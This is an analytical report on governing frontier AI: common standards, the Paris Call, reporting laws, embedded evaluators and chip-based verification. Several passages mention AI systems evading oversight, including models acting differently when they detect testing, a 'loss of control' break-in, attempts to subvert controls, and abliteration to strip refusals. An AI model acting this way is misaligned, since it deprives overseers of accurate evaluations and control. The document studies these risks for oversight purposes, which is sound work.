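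Measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement is the newest part and probably the hardest. OpenAI has no counterpart to Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research that AI leads, and such a figure can change greatly with the unit chosen. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks. AI systems do 60 that would each take a person one hour, and people do 40 that each take ten hours. AI then does 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the work measured in hours. Neither figure measures whether research as a whole is speeding up, which is what other countries would most like to know. A standard would need to specify the unit, and ideally someone outside the company would do the counting.

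OpenAI wrote that the standards it was asking for "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and that each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. The standard-setters would therefore have no power to approve models, but a government could still make compliance with the standards a condition of release.

OpenAI compares its plan with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. It had earlier likened shared standards among AI companies to building codes and fire standards. These comparisons support a stricter regime than the one OpenAI proposes, because aviation and building standards work partly through officials' power to refuse permission. Aviation authorities certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and many cities inspect a building before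 anyone moves in.

According to Kumari, in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that companies' safety frameworks could eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI has also promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

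A later proposal from OpenAI moves in that direction. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a series of capability limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one common measure of progress. A lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and is available during training, but companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and divide it into units in the same way. It is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is presumably why OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. According to the summary, the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

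OpenAI describes the United States as "well positioned" to lead because of its lead in AI and its influence over global networks in finance, trade, defence and technology. The company warns that a fragmented system will develop around the United States if it holds back, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards*. A simpler argument is that most frontier developers are American, and a standard without their government's support would have little force. But OpenAI's list of ten countries whose institutes could take part omits China, which also has an institute, and American leadership might make it harder to include China later.

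### The network of AI safety institutes

The institutes on OpenAI's list are government bodies like AISI. They cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which CAISI set up in 2024, according to InfoCom. Most plans for common standards build on this network because its members, unlike most other public bodies, employ people who know how to test frontier models.

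The members differ greatly in size and funding. The Indian Express reports that AISI, the British institute, has about 100 employees and £360 million in government backing, whereas CAISI, the American centre, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The two sums are not strictly comparable, since the second covers a single year, but AISI is clearly larger and better funded. OpenAI would still have CAISI lead the work.

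AISI may do more for standardisation by giving its tools away than any committee could. It has published a playbook for building an evaluation platform, with links to open-source code, and suggests that other organisations model their own systems on the design. Institutes that run the same software will be able to compare results much more easily, even without a formal agreement. They will also tend to miss the same problems, so it would be unwise for every institute to rely only on the same tests.

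Agreements between pairs of countries supplement the network. Britain and Australia have agreed to exchange staff, carry out joint research and develop international best practice for testing AI, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. AISI (2026) has also addressed developers' practices in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, which gives its view of the emerging challenges that frontier AI organisations face.

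The institutes need access to models for all of this work, and they cannot take it for granted. AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In a letter published in September 2026, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement is.

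A common test is of little use to an institute that cannot access the model. The best remedy would be for institutes to accept one another's results, so that one with access could test on behalf of the rest. This would require strict procedures, which standards are meant to provide, and trust in a foreign government's testers. If the reports about the White House are correct, even close allies do not yet trust one another's testers enough to do this.

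### The Paris Call

The most ambitious attempt so far to get governments and companies behind common standards was a meeting on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the Dutch government published as the Paris Declaration. Companies had already made more specific promises in Seoul in 2024, in a text of their own, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites those promises as groundwork. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), France presented the Paris Call as the first declaration to contain commitments by AI companies to a coordinated international response, which is true only in a narrow sense given the Seoul promises.

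Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards that keep pace with the models. The framework would focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on risks from autonomy and misalignment, including loss of control. The signatories recognise that the institutes' network can help make methods and results comparable. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. Outsiders could check whether the repository exists, but they could not check most of the other promises.

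The clause on responsibility is the strongest in the document. In the full text on Government.nl, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. The commitment covers only standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised, so it has no content in a country whose authorities have done neither.

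Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment would therefore cover an unreleased model such as the one in the Hugging Face case. Developers also promise to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already limits outside access could keep doing so without violating the commitment.

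Other parts commit developers to less. Developers acknowledge the risk from abliteration (altering a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests) but do not promise specific steps against it. They recognise the importance of monitoring, internal testing and protected reporting lines, and will work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight. Policymakers recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders.

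The Paris Call's signatories commit in general terms to sharing information, reporting and early warning on incidents. On the details, they only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Paris Call doesn't define an incident or set a severity scale or a deadline for warnings, so its own signatories could still define incidents differently. Policymakers do firmly promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

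### Who signed, and whether it matters

Sources differ on which states signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the same six, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Its nine states are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the Dutch government may have listed participants as signatories.

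The ten companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, though the Dutch list omits Sakana. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio. The text is still open for others to sign.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. No Chinese developer is among the ten companies. The Call therefore has two of the leading American developers but neither of the governments with authority over most frontier AI. Macron exaggerated when he said that the meeting had secured "commitments from everyone", as NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reports. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting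 that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement. The text has no timetable or sanctions, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. A signatory could publish thorough test results showing that its model is dangerous, release the model anyway, and still claim to have kept most of its promises.

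Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that shared limits require shared measurements. A limit on models' hacking ability is of little use if two institutes cannot agree on how capable a model is. A binding rule adopted while testing methods are immature might also keep a poor test in law for years. And voluntary commitments sometimes become binding, as they did in California, where a company can now be fined for breaking its own safety framework.

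This is a good reason to start with measurement, but not to leave out dates. The Seoul companies set a deadline for publishing their frameworks, so outsiders could see which of them missed it. The Paris signatories set no dates, so nobody can show that one of them is late. They could have promised a common incident definition or a working repository by a certain month without settling any of the harder questions about limits.

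The absence of sanctions is easier to defend at this stage, because Canada or Norway could do little to punish an American developer, and a threat of penalties might have kept OpenAI and Anthropic away. Common standards would still make it easier to detect a company or country that takes more risks than it admits. In the two-party example, though, detection deters cheating only because the other side responds by ending its own restraint, and the Paris signatories have not promised any restraint.

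## Reporting by developers and evaluators inside companies

Common tests and incident definitions only help if somebody is required to report test results and incidents. A reporting law has to specify what triggers the duty to report, what the developer reports and to whom, who checks the report, and what the regulator can do next. Some researchers would rather check developers through their chips and data centres than rely on what developers report, but the laws that governments have passed so far mostly start with developers' own reports.

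### Compute thresholds

The trigger is usually training compute, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only part of the network for each token, only the parameters in use count.

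Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly ten times the 10²⁵ threshold for the EU's strictest duties on general-purpose AI, but just below the 10²⁶ threshold for duties under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

Thresholds like these become outdated quickly because better algorithms let developers get the same result with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model as capable as the one above would need 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.6 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below even the EU's threshold.

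Developers also do more and more work after pre-training, the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. An estimate based on pre-training tokens leaves out the compute this uses. In the example, reinforcement learning that used just 5% as much compute as pre-training would take the total past 10²⁶, so it matters whether a law counts it. GovAI's September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion mentions that developers may be able to improve one model repeatedly after training. A rule triggered only by a single large run might then not apply for a long time.

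Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. The 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it produces. If it reasons for a million tokens before answering instead of a thousand, it uses a thousand times as much compute and may solve much harder problems, but its training compute stays the same.

A fixed threshold can also cover too much. Training GPT-4 took about twice as much compute as the EU's threshold, so the EU still presumes that a model of that size poses a systemic risk, although it is now far behind the frontier. Lawmakers have partly addressed both problems. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, and American bills often add a threshold for revenue or for the cost of compute. A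 revenue threshold exempts small companies such as start-ups, even if they have a dangerous model.

GovAI's paper suggests a threshold based on how good a company's systems are at AI research. This tracks the actual risk more closely, but nobody can know whether the rule applies to a company until someone has tested its systems.

### What the laws make visible

In the EU, a developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how to meet these obligations. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

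California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. CSIS found the same four duties in all three and in the EU's rules. A developer must write a safety framework, assess its models' risks, act to reduce those risks, and publish the framework, often with redactions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU code vary the deadline with severity. The biggest disagreement is over whether an outsider must check any of this.

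| Rules | Who has to report | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP or designated by the Commission | Not compulsory under the Act itself |
| **California (S.B. 53)** | Large frontier developers | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| **New York (RAISE Act)** | Large frontier developers | As in California |
| **Illinois (S.B. 315)** | Large frontier developers | Compulsory |
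| **US federal process** | Nobody, since companies volunteer | Government testing before release, by agreement |

Legislators removed requirements for outside assessment from drafts of both the California and New York laws. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government access to models before release. CAISI, the American testing centre, has agreements for such access with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

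State authorities can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's claim is an allegation, but a lawsuit may reveal documents that companies have no duty to report.

Under these laws, the public can see how a company says it handles severe risks, and the company's regulator learns of incidents that are serious enough. CSIS reports that the American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts harms such as disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. Foreign governments can read the published frameworks, but the confidential reports go to the company's home regulator. Foreign governments may also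 be unable to test the models themselves. On 12 June, the American government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for anyone who was not a US citizen.

The laws provide the least information about what happens before a model is released. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. GovAI's paper concludes that existing reporting laws either cover this internal use inadequately or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

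OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, had the same gap. It asked Congress to require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which would have left out the Hugging Face break-in less than six weeks later. The standards that OpenAI proposed in September also cover incidents during testing.

### What companies would have to report about automated research

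GovAI's paper contains the most detailed proposal for closing this gap. Its more than 20 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, though they wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports. They urge governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of indicators, both to the government and to outside auditors:

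- **Automation**: the share of research contributions that AI systems produce.
- **Pace**: how fast AI is improving, for example through more efficient algorithms.
- **Spending**: how the research budget divides between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research.
- **Decisions and oversight**: where the company relies on AI in high-stakes research decisions, how people oversee those systems, how it decides to use them more widely, and what incidents they have caused.

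The spending figures bear on whether automated research would speed up or slow down. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each further doubling of total effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

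If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last, so progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays the same. The paper cites estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

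The need to test ideas may well also hinder an explosion driven by software alone. The limited evidence suggests that such an explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to that used in the largest training runs. It is unclear whether it does, and companies could answer that better than anyone. They could also supply the spending data needed for better estimates of *r*.

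*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen metrics and warns that no single one is reliable. For example, if a company lets AI make more of its high-stakes decisions, that may only mean the AI has improved, but there is good reason to worry if reviewers also find more defects in the AI's work.

Some of the metrics are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report four of them to governments in confidence: AI use in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert controls, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Governments might see only totals for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets and might make other countries more willing to share their own totals, but a total could hide one company advancing faster than the rest.

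CSET doubts that such data would settle the debate over an intelligence explosion. Experts who disagree about it also disagree about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same data differently, and an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. This seems right, but a regulator who cannot predict where automated research will lead can still use the indicators to see whether a company's staff have largely stopped reviewing what their AI systems do.

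### Why evaluators would work inside companies

A company might get its figures wrong or choose the most flattering way to calculate them. GovAI's paper therefore suggests that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or placing auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. It gives two American precedents: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks.

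An embedded evaluator is an outside expert with continuing access to the inside of an AI company. In the fullest version, the evaluator gets a desk and a company laptop, reads training records and internal discussions, runs tests on unreleased models and interviews staff in private. The evaluator then writes a report, the company removes any secrets, and the evaluator publishes the rest.

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. And models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, so their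 behaviour may be misleading. Apollo Research has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

METR had already tried a lighter form of access. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the four companies. The report states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

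METR (2026) also reviewed the chapter of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger from models that automate research. It published two versions of its review, with an account of how it did the review, and promised a further version if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected its opinions. Readers could compare the company's argument with an outsider's assessment of it, which a published safety framework alone does not allow.

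### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised and did

In an essay of 12 September 2026 on pacing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would follow. Both men promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. Later that month their companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which also calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

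On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix any problems before they became public. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication helps attackers, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company's oversight is poor.

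In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

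Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The company now has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes.

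OpenAI named its evaluators a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and each has its own task and terms. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Talking to staff** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; for others, the team has to involve OpenAI |
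| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| **Publication** | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, which METR may criticise publicly | OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

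Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developer and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so.

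METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than auditing.

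This is less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

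Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He still thinks the arrangement breaks Altman's pledge, though it may satisfy the looser White House accord, the commitment OpenAI mentioned in its announcement. That seems fair, but the pilots are new, and neither company's evaluators have had long to produce results.

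### Independence

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team at Anthropic works separately from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's protocols include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

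Companies still pick their own evaluators under these arrangements. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving the individual members of each team as well, and for setting different terms for each organisation. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. A company might also want to own its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

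Certification and public funding would help make outside assessors more independent of the companies they assess. In its June blueprint, OpenAI proposed that CAISI certify outside assessors and support new ones with grants, and that large developers undergo a compliance audit every year. CAISI would also have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. If a government agency assigned assessors to companies as well as certifying them, the assessors would depend much less on those companies, but other countries might doubt their independence from the government.

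### Trade secrets

Companies have real secrets to protect, and some evaluators also work for their competitors. Anthropic says it withholds model architecture for this reason, but will consider sharing details when they matter enough.

The same information can be both commercially valuable and important for judging a risk, a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters. For example, to check a company's claim about how much more efficient its algorithms have become, an evaluator might need the very design details that Anthropic withholds.

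A rule that lets evaluators say what they could not see is probably the best available compromise. Readers learn that something is missing and whether the evaluator thinks it matters, without learning the secret itself. METR may disclose such gaps in its work with Anthropic, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. SecureBio is more restricted because it cannot publish anything without approval.

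### Self-reported measures

The best-known measures of automated research still come from the companies, which can choose what to measure. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, but that AI did only 26% of the company's research and development with light supervision in August. Both figures may be accurate, but a company could quote the first to impress investors or the second to reassure a regulator.

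Evaluators with access to the logs could check the second figure without repeating all the work. They might draw 400 tasks at random and judge for themselves how much supervision each one needed. If the true share were 26%, an estimate from a sample of that size would usually be within about four percentage points of it. The evaluators could still disagree with Anthropic about what counts as light supervision, but readers would at least know what the disagreement was about.

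Finding something that nobody has thought to measure is much harder. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones. The three investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered markedly less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. A team of six with several months will do better, but it will probably also need AI to read the logs.

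Embedded evaluation has a further weakness for other countries, because the evaluators described here all work at American companies, by invitation, and foreign governments see only what the evaluators publish. Teams that included experts from several countries might be more convincing. But a government that suspects an American company of hiding a training run, or suspects the US government of helping, will not be satisfied by a report whose authors saw only what the company agreed to show them.

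## Verifying compliance through chips and data centres

Verification lets a government check whether a rival is hiding a training run without taking the rival's word for it. Most proposals start with hardware because, while anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, AI chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house, power and cool. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, frontier AI depends on chips, inspectors can measure how much computing they do, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

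### How many chips a large training run needs

The number of chips follows from the size of the run, the speed of each chip and the time available:

chips = training compute ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds).

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. Chips run below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts, so the whole run would draw about 32 megawatts.

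A longer run or a faster chip brings the number down.

| Length of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Chips four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **30 days** | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| **90 days** | 32,000 | 8,000 |
| **One year** | 7,900 | 2,000 |

A developer trying to evade the rules benefits from training more slowly, but a year-long run gives inspectors four times as long to notice it as a three-month run, and rivals may have overtaken the model by the time it is finished. Faster chips reduce the number needed, but each usually draws more electricity, so power use falls by less than the chip count.

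The number of chips also depends on the limit. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found in published proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching the lowest in 90 days would take about 320 chips, and reaching the highest would take about 320,000. A state could put 320 chips in almost any commercial building, but 320,000 would need as much electricity as a small city. People who disagree about whether verification is feasible may have different limits in mind.

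### What inspectors would have to establish

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers three example goals for a verification regime: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and showing that the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. It assumes that the party trying to cheat is a well-resourced state, which makes verification much harder than when a company is hiding something from its own regulator.

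*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each country confidentially report which large groups of chips it has and what they have computed. Inspectors must then check that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that there are no large groups of undeclared chips. If all four conditions hold, no large violation has occurred.

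A party that wants to cheat has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, it will hide a data centre and face about a 20% chance of detection, which is too low to deter cheating in the two-party example.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks without the others.

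| Layer | Source of the evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features on chips** | Records that the chips themselves produce and sign | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| **Network taps** | Data that passes between chips | Designs |
| **Analogue sensors** | Power draw and other physical signals, combined with re-running declared work | Laboratory tests |
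| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff who choose to report a violation | Possible at short notice |
| **Interviews** | Staff who give a violation away | Possible at short notice |
| **National intelligence** | Spying, intercepted communications and hacking | In use for other purposes |

Several layers of verification can make up for one another's gaps. If three layers each catch a violation 40% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one will catch it 78% of the time. The failures will not be fully independent in practice, because a state that can deceive one set of inspectors may have experience deceiving others.

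### Registers and the supply chain

Inspectors would record each new chip when it leaves the factory and track it through packaging, sale and installation until it is destroyed. They would check the location and owner of a random sample along the way. This is feasible because few firms make the necessary parts and equipment. TSMC is one, three others make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

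Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for new chips, since in the worst case governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved. They do not consider a secret factory for frontier chips feasible today. Theft in transit is a more realistic worry, especially if a violation needs only a few hundred chips. Their analysis does not cover legal or commercial resistance.

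Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. That would be enough for about 30 runs like the one above. Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, although it was not meant to include smaller sites.

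Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show the chip's maximum distance from each server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before inspectors could rely on this method.

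For developers who rent their chips, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notification before providing computing power. The board considers the scheme technically feasible. But it would miss a developer who rents from a cloud company in a country outside the agreement, or a state that owns its own chips.

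### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can observe a country without its permission, which makes them attractive for finding undeclared sites. Large data centres are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten show how this sign disappears as sites get smaller.

| H100-equivalent chips | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on so small a building |
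| **1,000** | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and hotels |
| **100** | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is one study using public tools, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but none of the operators in the sample were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state determined to conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips might succeed, though hiding the larger site would be difficult.

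Electricity records have much the same limits. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A site drawing only 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the local utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could refuse or fake.

The 32,000-chip run would probably show up if it took place at one site. If a state spread the same chips over 32 sites, neither method would reliably find them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of any agreement to fail. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerned chips whose location is already known.

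### Inspectors inside data centres

Inspectors could start work sooner than any new monitoring device could be deployed. They would visit declared data centres, count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to show whether anyone moved them. They could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technology that is not ready.

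Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They also can visit an undeclared site only after other information has led them to it.

If doubts remain about what the chips are doing, their owner can switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, since inspectors can easily tell that a whole building has no power. It is also very wasteful, because the chips sit idle. The technical methods that follow mainly let permitted work continue, so countries could in theory sign an agreement without them if they accepted that waste.

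### Security features on the chips

AI chips already have some features that could help with verification. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could record which program and data the chip used to produce a result, and sign the record with the chip's secret key. Inspectors would then know what each chip had computed without having to infer it from outside.

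Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed, so that even a hidden data centre would soon become useless. This would give whoever issues the licences power over another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see the licences without being able to withhold them.

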